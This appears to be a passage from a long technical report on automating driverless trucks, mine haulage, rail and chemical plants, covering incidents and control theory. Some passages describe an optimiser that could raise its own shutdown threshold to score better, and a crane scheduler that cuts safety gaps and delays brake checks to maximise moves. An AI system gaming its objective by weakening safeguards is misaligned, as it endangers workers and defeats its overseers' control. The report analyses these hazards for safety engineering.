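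So far the business is small. Aurora had 25 trucks in operation in mid-2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Its quarterly revenue was $2 million and its loss was about $270 million. Aurora then planned to add 20 trucks a week from early December, which would add only about 80 by the end of the month. The half a million miles driven since the launch is also modest, since one long-haul driver may cover about 100,000 miles a year.

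Most of these figures come from the companies. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, has asked Congress to require data disclosure. Texas now makes operators register and draw up emergency plans with local police, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Neither step would reveal how often a safety driver has to take over, probably the most useful figure for comparing the supervised routes.

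Driverless road freight elsewhere also includes short trips and trials. In 2025 the Swedish company Einride sent an electric truck with no cab from Sweden into Norway and filed the customs declaration electronically. A 2026 pilot in Antwerp concerns the harder link between a port and its inland customers. It is unconfirmed how far inland its trucks go and whether any of them travel without a person aboard. If the terminal's gate rejects a truck's booking on such a route, a human driver can get out and ask, but a driverless truck needs some other person or system to respond.

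### How far ahead must the sensors reach?

A truck on an open highway has to be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay between detecting an obstacle and braking, and a is the deceleration. Assume a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a dry road. At 65 mph, or 29.1 m/s, the truck travels 14.5 m before the brakes act and another 105.5 m while braking. For a wet road, assume that the deceleration falls to 2.5 m/s².

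| Speed | Road | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | Dry | 14.5 m | 105.5 m | about 120 m |
| 85 mph | Dry | 19 m | 180.5 m | about 200 m |
| 65 mph | Wet | 14.5 m | 169 m | about 183 m |
| 85 mph | Wet | 19 m | 289 m | about 308 m |

Going from 65 to 85 mph raises speed by 31% but braking distance by 71%, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. These figures are illustrative, since the truck's load, tyres and brake condition and the slope of the road would all change them.

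MicroVision (2026), which supplies lidar to Kodiak, claims reliable detection beyond 250 m. If 250 m is the limit, the truck has a good margin in three of the four cases but would need another 58 m to stop from 85 mph on a wet road. Under the same assumptions, it could travel at no more than about 76 mph on the wet road and stop within 250 m. Software can apply such a speed limit automatically, provided it detects that the road is slippery.

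The range also depends on what is in the road. A dark tyre lying flat returns much less laser light than the back of a car. The software may need several readings to tell debris from spray, and each second of delay at 65 mph adds 29 m to the stopping distance. An engineer could make the truck brake at the first faint reading, but then it would sometimes brake hard for nothing with other traffic close behind.

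No onboard sensor can detect a stopped car hidden behind the crest of a hill. Suppose the car comes into view when the truck is 150 m away, on the same wet road. At 65 mph the truck needs 183 m to stop, so it hits the car at about 29 mph. It could stop in time only if it came over the crest at about 58 mph or less.

### What an instrumented road adds

Texas's transport department and a company called Cavnue chose a 21-mile stretch of State Highway 130, a toll road east of Austin, for a project that uses roadside sensors to send warnings to freight trucks. The number of driverless trucks that use these warnings in regular service is unconfirmed.

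Roadside cameras, radar or lidar cover overlapping stretches of road, and a computer combines their readings into one picture of the traffic. When a car stops beyond the crest of a hill, the system sends its position to approaching trucks. A truck that receives the warning 1 km away has 34 seconds at 65 mph before it reaches the car, so it can slow gently or change lanes well before its own sensors detect the car. The system can also report ice, a queue or a closed lane.

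The warning has to reach the truck while it is still accurate. If a message is two seconds old, a truck at 65 mph has moved 58 m since the sensor took the reading, and the hazard may have moved too. The truck has to check the time on each message and match the reported position to the correct lane on its own map.

A bigger problem arises if operators come to rely on the system. If a truck uses warnings only as a reason to slow down, a failed sensor leaves it no worse off than on an ordinary road. But an operator might save a little time on every trip by letting its trucks cross the crest in the rain at 65 mph instead of 58, expecting the road's sensors to warn them of a stopped car. If the sensor at that crest fails when a car is stopped ahead, the truck receives no warning, continues at 65 and hits the car.

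In the safer design, the roadside system regularly sends a message confirming that it is working and that the lane is clear, and the truck drops back to 58 mph whenever a new message fails to arrive. This doesn't catch a sensor that wrongly reports a clear lane, and a failure in the radio network would slow every truck on the stretch at once.

A developer can also make the road easier for driverless trucks by keeping other traffic off it. At AllianceTexas, a large logistics development near Fort Worth, a $20 million bridge will connect a BNSF rail terminal to a container depot. Land Line reports that an automated gate will keep ordinary traffic off the three-lane bridge, which the developer expected to finish in late 2026. A separate road makes sense for a short, busy trip between two yards, but building one for the 230 miles between Dallas and Houston would cost far more.

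### AutoHaul

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs driverless trains between the company's iron ore mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region and its ports on the coast. The trains are about 2.4 km long. Staff supervise them from an operations centre in Perth, roughly 1,500 km away.

Unlike a truck, the train relies on the signalling system to find a clear path. The line is divided into sections, and equipment on the track detects which of them hold a train. When a controller in Perth sets a route, the signalling system checks that the sections are free, locks the points in position and gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to proceed to a particular place. An onboard computer drives the train, using the speed limits, the gradients and the end point of the authority to calculate continuously when to brake so that the train stops before that point. As the train moves on,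 the signalling system extends its authority and releases the track behind it for the next train.

A heavy train needs this because of its long stopping distance. At 70 km/h, with an assumed deceleration of 0.1 m/s², a loaded train takes roughly 1.9 km to stop, more than seven times the 250 m range that MicroVision claims for its truck lidar. A camera on the locomotive could show a controller what the train is about to hit, but usually too late to prevent the collision.

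The arrangement also handles lost communications. If the radio link fails, the train receives no new authority, so it brakes and stops at the end of the authority it already has. A truck on an instrumented road would need the same rule, but it has to share the lane with drivers who move without such authority.

However, signalling protects a train only from hazards the system can detect or already has on record. It may miss cattle, a washed-out embankment or a car on the line. Level crossings are the most obvious weak point, because the public has to cross Rio Tinto's private track there. The crossings have warning lights and barriers, and staff in Perth can watch them on camera. But if a truck stalls on the rails shortly before a train is due, neither the onboard computer nor a controller can stop 2.4 km of loaded wagons in time. Faults and repairs can also take a train outside normal procedure,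 as in May 2024, when an AutoHaul train ran into stationary wagons.

Owning the line makes this much easier. Rio Tinto controls the mines, track, trains and port terminals, so it can fit compatible equipment everywhere and change the timetable without negotiating with another railway. The cargo is nearly always the same, and few people live along the route. A national railway that wanted to copy AutoHaul would have to equip the trains of every company that uses its tracks, fit freight around passenger services and protect far more crossings. A highway authority has even less control because it can't require every car on Interstate 45 to report its position before entering the next mile.

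## How much of an industrial park can run under automatic control?

Software already makes most of the minute-to-minute adjustments inside each plant in an industrial park, but decisions that affect several companies usually still need people. Rio Tinto could automate its railway partly because it owned everything from the mine to the port. In a park, pipes may connect plants with different owners, budgets and control rooms.

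Automation is patchy even inside the plants. Van der Bijl (2023), in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, cites expert estimates that more than 65% of control loops underperform and up to 30% run in manual mode. Anand (2021), in *Closed-loop AI Enables Autonomous Process Manufacturing*, instead describes the process industries as highly automated for the most part. Van der Bijl works for Yokogawa, which makes control systems, and Anand also writes from a vendor's viewpoint, so both have an interest in showing room for improvement.

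### What the companies share

Chempark consists of three chemical sites in western Germany, at Leverkusen, Dormagen and Krefeld-Uerdingen. Chempark says its companies often produce for their immediate neighbours, which removes the need to transport some materials. The companies share roads, sewers, railway tracks and quays, and get steam, gas, electricity, cooling, heat and water from the park's networks. Currenta, which operates the park, also provides compressed air and technical gases, treats wastewater, burns waste and runs a fire department.

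Some of these services are easy to automate. A compressor can hold the pressure in an air pipe with one control loop, but a fire crew still has to check the site in person. Sharing services creates new ways for one company to harm another. If a plant releases a toxic batch into the sewer, it can kill the bacteria that treat the whole park's wastewater, and the treatment works may then have to turn away waste from plants that did nothing wrong.

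### How one plant changes another's steam

Chemical plants use steam for heating and to drive machinery. Suppose a park's pipes hold 3.3 tonnes of it, and the boilers supply exactly as much as the plants take out. Plant A then starts another reactor and draws an extra 20 tonnes an hour. If the temperature stays roughly constant, the pressure P changes at the rate

dP/dt ≈ P · (S − D) / M

where S is the supply, D is the demand and M is the mass of steam in the pipes. The shortfall is a third of a tonne a minute, so the pressure drops by about a tenth in the first minute. A large boiler may need several minutes to catch up.

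Plant B heats a distillation column from the same pipes. Steam at lower pressure condenses at a lower temperature, so the column receives less heat. B's controller opens the steam valve to bring the temperature back up. If the valve had stayed where it was, less steam would have passed through it, easing the shortage. Both plants' controllers are working correctly, but together they keep lowering the pressure. Software for the whole network could cut off some users automatically, provided the companies had already agreed whose production would stop.

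A real case at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, went much further. The complex had a refinery, chemical plants and a power station that supplied steam to both sides of a public road. The *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003) by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the trouble to the construction of an ethanol plant. Someone digging a trench for the plant's electricity supply probably damaged an existing 33,000-volt cable, which failed on 29 May 2000. The nearest circuit breaker should have isolated the cable but didn't, so breakers further up the network cut power to three substations.

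The refinery and the chemical plants on the north side shut down at once. Other plants still had power, but they depended on the north side for cooling water, feedstock and the steam that their flares needed to burn waste gas properly. Staff eventually had to shut down an ethylene plant and an oil and gas processing plant as well.

The power cut also stopped the pumps that kept water out of the tunnels carrying steam pipes under the road. The tunnels flooded, and on 7 June an 18-inch steam main burst, throwing debris across the road. Human Factors 101's *BP Grangemouth* attributes the rupture to a steam trap (a device that drains condensed water) that somebody had closed for an inspection and never reopened. Nobody was seriously hurt. BP owned all the plants and had put them under one management team that April, an advantage that a park with several owners wouldn't have.

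### Layers of plant control

Each basic controller, usually a PID loop, holds one temperature, flow or level at its target. These controllers interfere with each other when one adjustment affects several measurements. For example, adding heat to a distillation column changes both the product's purity and the liquid level.

Predictive control coordinates the loops. It uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of possible adjustments over the next few minutes or hours, then chooses the sequence that does best on a formula such as

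minimise Σ (y_k − r_k)² + λ Σ (Δu_k)²

Here y_k is the predicted measurement at step k, r_k is its target, Δu_k is the change in the controller's output, and λ sets the penalty for abrupt changes. Limits on pressure or valve position rule out some sequences of adjustments altogether. The controller makes only the first adjustment in the chosen sequence, then takes new measurements and recalculates. It normally sends its results to the PID loops as set points.

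An optimiser chooses the targets, typically from prices and orders. When steam is expensive, it may lower the purity target towards the minimum in the customer's contract. Anand points out that conventional predictive control follows the targets it receives and does not look for the most profitable ones. Newer methods both choose the targets and follow them, but for a whole plant they need a very large model and a lot of computing.

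Learned software can work at different layers. Yokogawa (2022) describes AI that suggests targets to operators (advisory mode), AI that enters targets into the existing controllers, and AI that sets the valves directly, with no conventional controller in between.

Anand favours using learned software to choose targets. He reports that one such optimiser raised the average yield of a fermentation reactor by 4% over 400 batches, though this is a vendor's figure. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies learning to a reactor that makes polymers. The software improves the reactor's recipe, a planned series of targets that PID controllers usually follow. According to the paper, chemical plants have strict safety and quality limits, and engineers can rarely collect enough data by experimenting on a real plant. The paper's results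 come from a simulation.

Engineers can check a recipe before using it and limit the targets that software can set, but they have less chance to catch a mistake when the software moves valves all day.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Machine-learning software has been operating valves directly at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points.

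Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to provide the rest of the heat. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional and predictive control.

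Yokogawa's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that score well. A simple score for this column might be

score = −a · (level error)² − b · (steam used) − c · (impurity)

with engineers choosing the weights a, b and c. This is an illustration, not Yokogawa's formula, but it shows why the weights matter. If b is too large, the software can improve its score by saving steam while the level drifts.

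Trial and error on a working column would be dangerous, so the software learned on a simulator. Engineers then compared its choices with past and live data from the plant. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

The company let the software set the valves only after that. The software ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Control Global, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification.

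Operators still monitored the column and could return it to normal control at any time. During the trial, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the software, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. Fixed rules limited what the software could do. The plant also kept its alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met.

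Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the software after almost a year of testing. A manager at ENEOS Materials says it has now worked for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The companies claim that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, but according to a footnote in the announcement, the baseline is only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a fifth of the plant's steam, the whole plant would use 8% less.

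The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later account says a new version began work after the shutdown in early 2022. Both may be true if the announcement refers to a different shutdown. A model that needs revising after every overhaul would cost more to run, because it would also need checking again each time.

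A larger installation is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers run a process that removes acidic gases from natural gas by absorbing them in a liquid containing amines. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. It also reports a large drop in manual intervention, which means operators still step in sometimes. The detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

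All the performance figures for Yokkaichi and Fadhili come from the companies and lack independent confirmation. A more convincing trial would alternate weekly between the learned software and the best available alternative, with total energy use, product quality and every operator intervention published.

Staff at Yokkaichi next want to use the software in the plant that turns butadiene into rubber, and they expect this to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat and can speed up as it gets hotter, so a control error there could become dangerous much faster than a drifting liquid level.

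### Alarms, shutdowns and relief valves

Plants have several separate safeguards against control errors. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 10 bar. At 11 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to find the cause. At 12 bar an automatic shutdown system closes the feed valves without operator action. At 13 bar the gas pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which needs no electricity, software or operator, and escapes to a flare.

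This works best when one fault can't disable several safeguards at once. Suppose the pressure gets out of control once a year, operators miss one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected number of times a year that the pressure gets past all three safeguards is

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that the optimiser, the alarm and the shutdown system all rely on the same pressure sensor, and it starts reading low. The optimiser raises the pressure, no alarm sounds and the shutdown system does nothing. Only the relief valve is left. If the sensor failed this way once a year, the pressure would get past the relief valve about once a century, a thousand times as often.

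An optimiser adds to the problem because a plant is often most profitable when it runs close to a limit. Yokogawa lists getting closer to performance limits among the benefits of predictive control. The shutdown system therefore needs its own sensors, logic and valves, and the optimiser must not be able to change its settings. Otherwise, software scored on output could improve its score by raising the pressure at which the plant shuts down.

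Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a conference covered by Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Keeping the old alarms and interlocks is a sensible way to provide other barriers, but they add much less protection if they depend on the same measurements as the model.

A safeguard can also be out of action for years before anyone needs it. At Grangemouth, two small pieces of plastic had disabled the relay that should have tripped the circuit breaker. HSE thinks a worker may have left them there after a test, possibly in the 1980s, although it is hard put to explain how a test in 1993 could have missed them. Electricity flowed normally without the relay, so the fault did not show in ordinary operation.

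The same refinery had suffered an explosion in March 1987 that people felt up to 30 km away, according to HSE's *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery*. One lesson that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists is that a plant should disconnect an automatic trip only after carefully assessing the risk and checking that something else controls the hazard. An optimiser could work well for years while a trip in the layer below it was disconnected, and good production figures wouldn't reveal that the trip was missing.

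### AllianceTexas and Abu Dhabi

AllianceTexas is a 27,000-acre logistics and industrial development near Fort Worth, with a BNSF rail terminal, a cargo airport, warehouses and factories. In November 2025 the city council designated 1,400 acres of it as the Alliance Logistics District, according to Expansion Solutions' *New 1,400-acre logistics district at AllianceTexas enables autonomous vehicles* (2025). Companies may run partly or fully autonomous vehicles on the district's roads, and people without commercial licences may drive private yard trucks there, according to Dallas Innovates.

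Reports differ on whether driverless trucks are using these rights. CDLLife's *Autonomous trucking bridge planned between BNSF facility and Fort Worth warehouse* says that autonomous trucks have operated among the warehouses since November 2025. But the developer's own article, Hillwood's *Bridge for autonomous trucks coming to Alliance 'logistics hub'* (2026), says only that the district allows them. According to Land Line, the head of Alliance's innovation zone said in December that autonomous trucking "could be a big part" of its future. CDLLife may have mistaken the date of the permission for the start of a service.

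The gated bridge from the rail terminal was still a plan in April 2026, when Hillwood (2026) said both regular and autonomous trucks would use it. The terminal connects about a million shipments a year to the area, so automating even a small share of the trips would give useful evidence about reliability.

Gatik, which has a hub at the airport, makes a stronger claim of driverless work. Hoodline's *Robot Rigs Roll Through North Texas as Driverless Tests Hit High Gear* (2026) reports that Gatik said in January 2026 its box trucks made daily deliveries with no driver or observer aboard. Gatik counts thousands of driverless miles and tens of thousands of driverless orders. These are company-wide totals, and one trip can carry many orders, so they don't show how many driverless trips Gatik makes at AllianceTexas. Other projects there are easy to confuse with driverless service. The developer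 Torc opened a hub after testing its trucks without a driver on a closed course, and Dallas Innovates' *ITS ConGlobal Rolls Out Remote Trucking Operations at the AllianceTexas MIZ* describes trucks that people drive remotely.

Abu Dhabi's plans are at an earlier stage. *Abu Dhabi launches pilot operation of autonomous trucks* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the emirate's transport authority began a supervised pilot in February 2026. The trucks run on dedicated routes in Khalifa Economic Zones Abu Dhabi (KEZAD), an industrial and logistics area. Menon, in *Abu Dhabi tests driverless trucks in first regional pilot*, calls them driverless, but whether anyone rode in them is unconfirmed. Officials hope for faster deliveries and lower costs, and describe the pilot as preparation for a commercial service.

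AD Ports Group, a partner in the project, also runs the neighbouring Khalifa Port, so it could equip both ends of the route. So far the pilot covers only the driving. The zone's companies would have to agree before software could also decide whose containers move first, and some of them would have to wait longer.

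## What changes when no person stands between measurement and action?

A driver or dispatcher makes mistakes, but can also notice when a reading is wrong or an order makes no sense. When software carries out its own decisions, a site avoids those human mistakes but no longer has a person in place to catch the software's mistakes.

### Fewer slips, different accidents

Software doesn't get tired on a night shift, and it can react faster than a driver. Some of the best evidence on how much this helps comes from mines, which have used driverless haul trucks since 2008. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US mine-safety research agency, reports a comparison by Rio Tinto. The company's driverless sites had about 0.27 near-collisions involving trucks per million truck hours, against 2.76 at its manual sites. Most of the driverless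 sites are in Australia, so other differences between the mines may explain part of the gap.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found a much smaller difference at one mine in Western Australia in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*. They examined 998 truck incidents of all kinds, including injuries to drivers' backs and damage to trucks, from the years when the mine switched to automation. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The paper also gives yearly rates for the two fleets combined, which fell by 91% over the period. None of these rates is above 858, so the combined average would be lower than the average for either fleet. That is impossible, so at least one set of figures is wrong or uses a different definition. The mine had filed many driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety,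 and the researchers found them only after widening their search.

The type of incident changed more clearly. When trucks had drivers, the most common hazard was a driver's lack of awareness. For example, some drivers tipped their loads at the crusher on a red light because a radio call had distracted them. With driverless trucks, the most common hazard was the condition of the road, including objects on it. The trucks couldn't tell tumbleweed from a vehicle, and several slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting something ahead.

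A driver's slip usually affects one truck. An error in the software's data, map or goal can affect every truck until somebody notices it.

### Correcting a queue with old data

Suppose a site controller tries to keep 20 trucks queuing at a storage block. It sends trucks elsewhere when the queue is too long and calls more when it is too short. In each cycle, the queue changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · [x(t−d) − target]

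Here x is the number of trucks in the queue, d is the age of the data in cycles, and k is the strength of the correction. If k is 0.8 and the data show five trucks too many, the controller sends four away.

To find out how strong the correction can be, let e be the gap between the queue and its target. With fresh data,

e(t+1) = (1 − k) · e(t)

so the gap shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. With data one cycle old, the rule becomes

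e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1)

If the gap is multiplied by z every cycle, then z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 0.25, z is complex, so the queue swings above and below its target. The swings change in size by a factor of √k each cycle, so they die away only if k is below 1. With data two cycles old, the equation becomes z³ − z² + k = 0 and the limit on k falls to about 0.62. For data d cycles old, the limit is 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)).

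The table shows what happens at a correction strength of 0.8 when five extra trucks join a queue that was on target.

| Age of data | Limit on k | Trucks at start | After 3 cycles | After 6 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One cycle | 1 | 25 | 17 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Two cycles | 0.62 | 25 | 21 | 12 | 31 | 4 |

In the last row, the queue is down to 17 after four cycles, but the controller is still using a reading of 25, so it sends four more trucks away. Later it acts on an outdated reading again and calls far too many. The sensor and the arithmetic are accurate throughout, so an engineer looking for a faulty part wouldn't find one.

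Queueing researchers have found similar thresholds. *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) models customers who choose between two queues based on out-of-date information about their lengths. The queues balance if the delay is short, but oscillate out of step once it exceeds a critical value. The model treats time as continuous, so its thresholds differ from the three limits above.

The simplest remedy is to make the controller correct less strongly, but it then responds more slowly to a real surge. Another is to use the rate at which the queue is changing. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) shows that queues can stay stable at longer delays when customers receive this rate along with the queue's length, if the designer weights the two correctly.

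A controller can also account for the orders it has already sent. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) describes earlier work by Atar and Lipshutz on a routing policy that estimates queue lengths partly from past decisions. In the example, the controller would subtract the trucks it had sent away since the last reading. If every truck had obeyed and nothing else had changed, the estimate would equal the true queue and the limit on k would return to 2.

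A dispatcher working from the same outdated data could overcorrect too. But a dispatcher who has just sent four trucks away will probably remember doing it, and can radio someone at the block to ask how long the queue is now.

### The intersection that was missing from the ground

Fresh data won't help if the controller's map doesn't match the site. The clearest example is in Significant Incident Report 226, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's workplace safety regulator. Haight and Burgess-Limerick place the accident at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine on 16 August 2014.

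Driverless trucks were hauling waste on the night shift. A control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or markings to show drivers that the intersection was there.

A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The driver didn't know the truck was about to turn, and tried to get out of the way after realising where it was going. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't react and stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

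WorkSafe WA lists three direct causes: the two paths crossed, the mine had released the loop for use without marking the intersection or telling people about it, and the truck was going too fast to avoid the cart after detecting it. The regulator also blames the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of that path when they collided.

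Detecting the cart wasn't enough because the truck needed about 42 m to stop, assuming a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s², and the cart was also moving.

A person gave the order to turn, so the site was not fully autonomous, but the truck had no driver. A driver looking for an unmarked turning in the dark might have slowed down or radioed for directions, and might have seen the cart's lights before starting to turn.

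The error can also be in the map. In May 2018, a driverless drill at another open pit crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. The cones were in the right place, but somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the control system. Workers saw the drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from a drill with an operator.

A control loop can keep acting after a collision. In May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator while reversing towards a programmed GPS position. Mine rules barred manually operated machines from that strip, but the excavator had moved into it and no collision-avoidance system was working. According to the regulator's investigation, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 m sideways and then hit it several more times. It kept reversing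 because it had not reached its target position. After about 14 seconds it lost traction and the control system shut it down. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

### Rain at Jimblebar

An accurate map can still omit something important. Late on 16 March 2019, heavy rain fell at Jimblebar, and an unloaded driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The unloaded truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

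BHP told Western Australia's mines regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed suddenly. *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, in the Australian mine-safety magazine AMSJ, reports that the regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated. The state already had a code of practice for autonomous mining, but Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the code's only guidance on heavy rain was a general line about suspending work in bad weather.

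The automated trucks couldn't recognise a wet road in advance, so they relied on traction control and on people setting lower speed limits for the affected stretches. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that control room operators can't see the road surface directly either and depend on staff in the pit to report its condition. Before automation, drivers could slow down when they saw rain, and they warned one another about slippery stretches.

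### How far evidence from mines applies to ports

Mines are useful evidence because they have run driverless trucks on a large scale, often converting a whole site and directing its trucks from a control room. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a count of 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. McNinch's *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, a US government presentation, gives a later estimate of more than 2,000, or about 3.5% of all haul trucks in use.

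Australian regulators also publish incident summaries. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia's summaries for January 2010 to May 2021. Ten were slides on wet roads. Another 18 involved a manually operated vehicle entering a truck's assigned path, and seven of those ended in a collision. By contrast, information about Auckland's collisions has come mainly from the port, the union and later reviews.

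The summaries don't give the trucks' operating hours, so we can't tell from them how often such incidents happen. Some of the incidents had little to do with automation. Lightning struck one truck, and people were driving three of the others. Public data are also scarce elsewhere. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment, probably because American mines had so little of it.

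Mine roads are unpaved and move with the digging, while port lanes are paved and mostly fixed. Slides and missing intersections should therefore be less common at a port, although a lane closed for repairs can create the same mismatch. Visiting vehicles are a harder problem for ports. A manually operated vehicle in a mine's driverless area must carry a device that shares its position or travel with an escort that has one. The haulage trucks that enter a port belong to many companies and normally have neither.

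### What happens when the goal leaves out a cost

An optimiser with fresh data and a correct map can still cause an accident if its goal leaves out something that matters. Suppose a site controller sets the gap between the vehicle at a quay crane and the next one in line. The crane takes 105 seconds to move a container. The waiting vehicle then has to drive forward its own length (15 m) plus the gap, at an average of 2 m/s.

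Reducing the gap from 15 m to 3 m cuts the time for moving up from 15 seconds to 9, which raises the crane's rate from 30 moves an hour to 31.6. If the goal is to maximise crane moves, the software will set the smaller gap.

Now suppose a vehicle's brakes have lost half their strength. It approaches its waiting place at 5 m/s and starts braking 5 m before it, the right distance for healthy brakes. With weak brakes it needs 10 m, so it overshoots by 5 m. If the gap between the waiting place and the next vehicle is 15 m, the vehicle stops with 10 m to spare, and a technician can find the fault from the log. If the gap is 3 m, it hits the next vehicle at about 8 km/h, possibly while the crane is lowering a container.

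The same software might decide when vehicles go to the workshop. Every check takes a vehicle out of service, so maximising crane moves also means putting checks off. Suppose each of 20 vehicles develops weak brakes about once in 100 days. With daily checks, a fault lasts about half a day, so on average 0.1 vehicles have weak brakes at any time. With checks every 30 days, the average is three vehicles. The software has made weak brakes 30 times as common and removed the space between vehicles that made them harmless, while its hourly figures have improved. A driver who felt the brakes weakening would probably report them and keep further back in the meantime.

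The software's goal could include a penalty for collisions, but this may not change its decision. If a vehicle with weak brakes overshoots at this crane once every 1,000 working hours, the smaller gap of 3 m gains about 1,600 moves between collisions, so software that counts a collision as a loss of 1,000 moves will still choose it. Where people could be hurt, a fixed minimum gap makes more sense. The optimiser will then tend to choose exactly that minimum, so whoever sets it has to include a margin for faults that nobody has thought of.

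Accident reports rarely describe the goal a site's software was pursuing, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. People can overlook costs too, especially when they work remotely. During Haight and Burgess-Limerick's visits to mines, someone suggested that remote supervisors of underground loaders may let the machines travel at speeds that increase maintenance, because the supervisors can't feel a rough road.

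### Accidents as inadequate control

The crane in the earlier example had a faulty part, its weak brakes, but the incident report on the water cart doesn't mention one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an account of accidents that covers both. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a problem of control. A site has to stay within certain limits, such as never letting two vehicles occupy the same piece of road, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible don't enforce those limits. Each person or machine acts on a model of the site, which may be out of date or incomplete.

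Leveson divides unsafe control actions into four kinds. The table tests them on Report 226.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Report 226 |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | Nobody marked the intersection or told the water cart's driver about it |
| Somebody takes an action that creates a hazard | The operator directed the truck to turn across the cart's path |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The mine released the loop before marking the intersection, and the truck couldn't brake in time |
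| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | No clear example |

Three of the four fit. The missing markings appear in two rows, so the categories overlap, and counting entries wouldn't show which cause mattered most. An analyst could argue that the truck's permission to turn lasted too long once the cart was approaching, but the report doesn't give the timings needed to check.

An investigation that looked only at the truck might recommend better sensors or a lower speed. Both would help, but the mine could still release another unmarked intersection the next day. Leveson's account also covers the people who release roads and the process they follow, which the regulator found inadequate. The Jimblebar slide fits her first kind because nobody lowered the speed limit when it rained.

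However, nearly any accident will fit at least one of these categories once the outcome is known. A harder test is to use them to find a missing sign before anyone hits a water cart. Leveson built a hazard-analysis procedure on the account to find such problems in advance.

One possible safeguard against the incident in Report 226 is for the control system to keep a new intersection closed until someone on site confirms that the signs are up. That person would also have to check the mapped coordinates against the ground, because at the drill site in 2018 the map was wrong even though the cones were in the right place.

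## Why are stopping, restarting and recovery dangerous?

A driverless machine normally stops when its control system cannot determine what to do. For example, a yard vehicle that loses a sensor or its radio link brakes and stays stopped until help arrives. This prevents many collisions, but it also puts the site into degraded mode, in which some normal functions are unavailable and people may have to walk among the machines to recover them. At two Australian mines, driverless trucks stopped after a communications fault and then moved off while people were close by.

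### What counts as a safe state?

Whether a machine is safe after a fault depends on which parts of it still work. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of research on road vehicles, treat a fault as a switch to a different mode, which can change how the vehicle moves. For each mode, the controller tries to keep the vehicle within a set of safe states S that meets this condition:

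for every state x in S, some available command u makes f(x, u) a state in S

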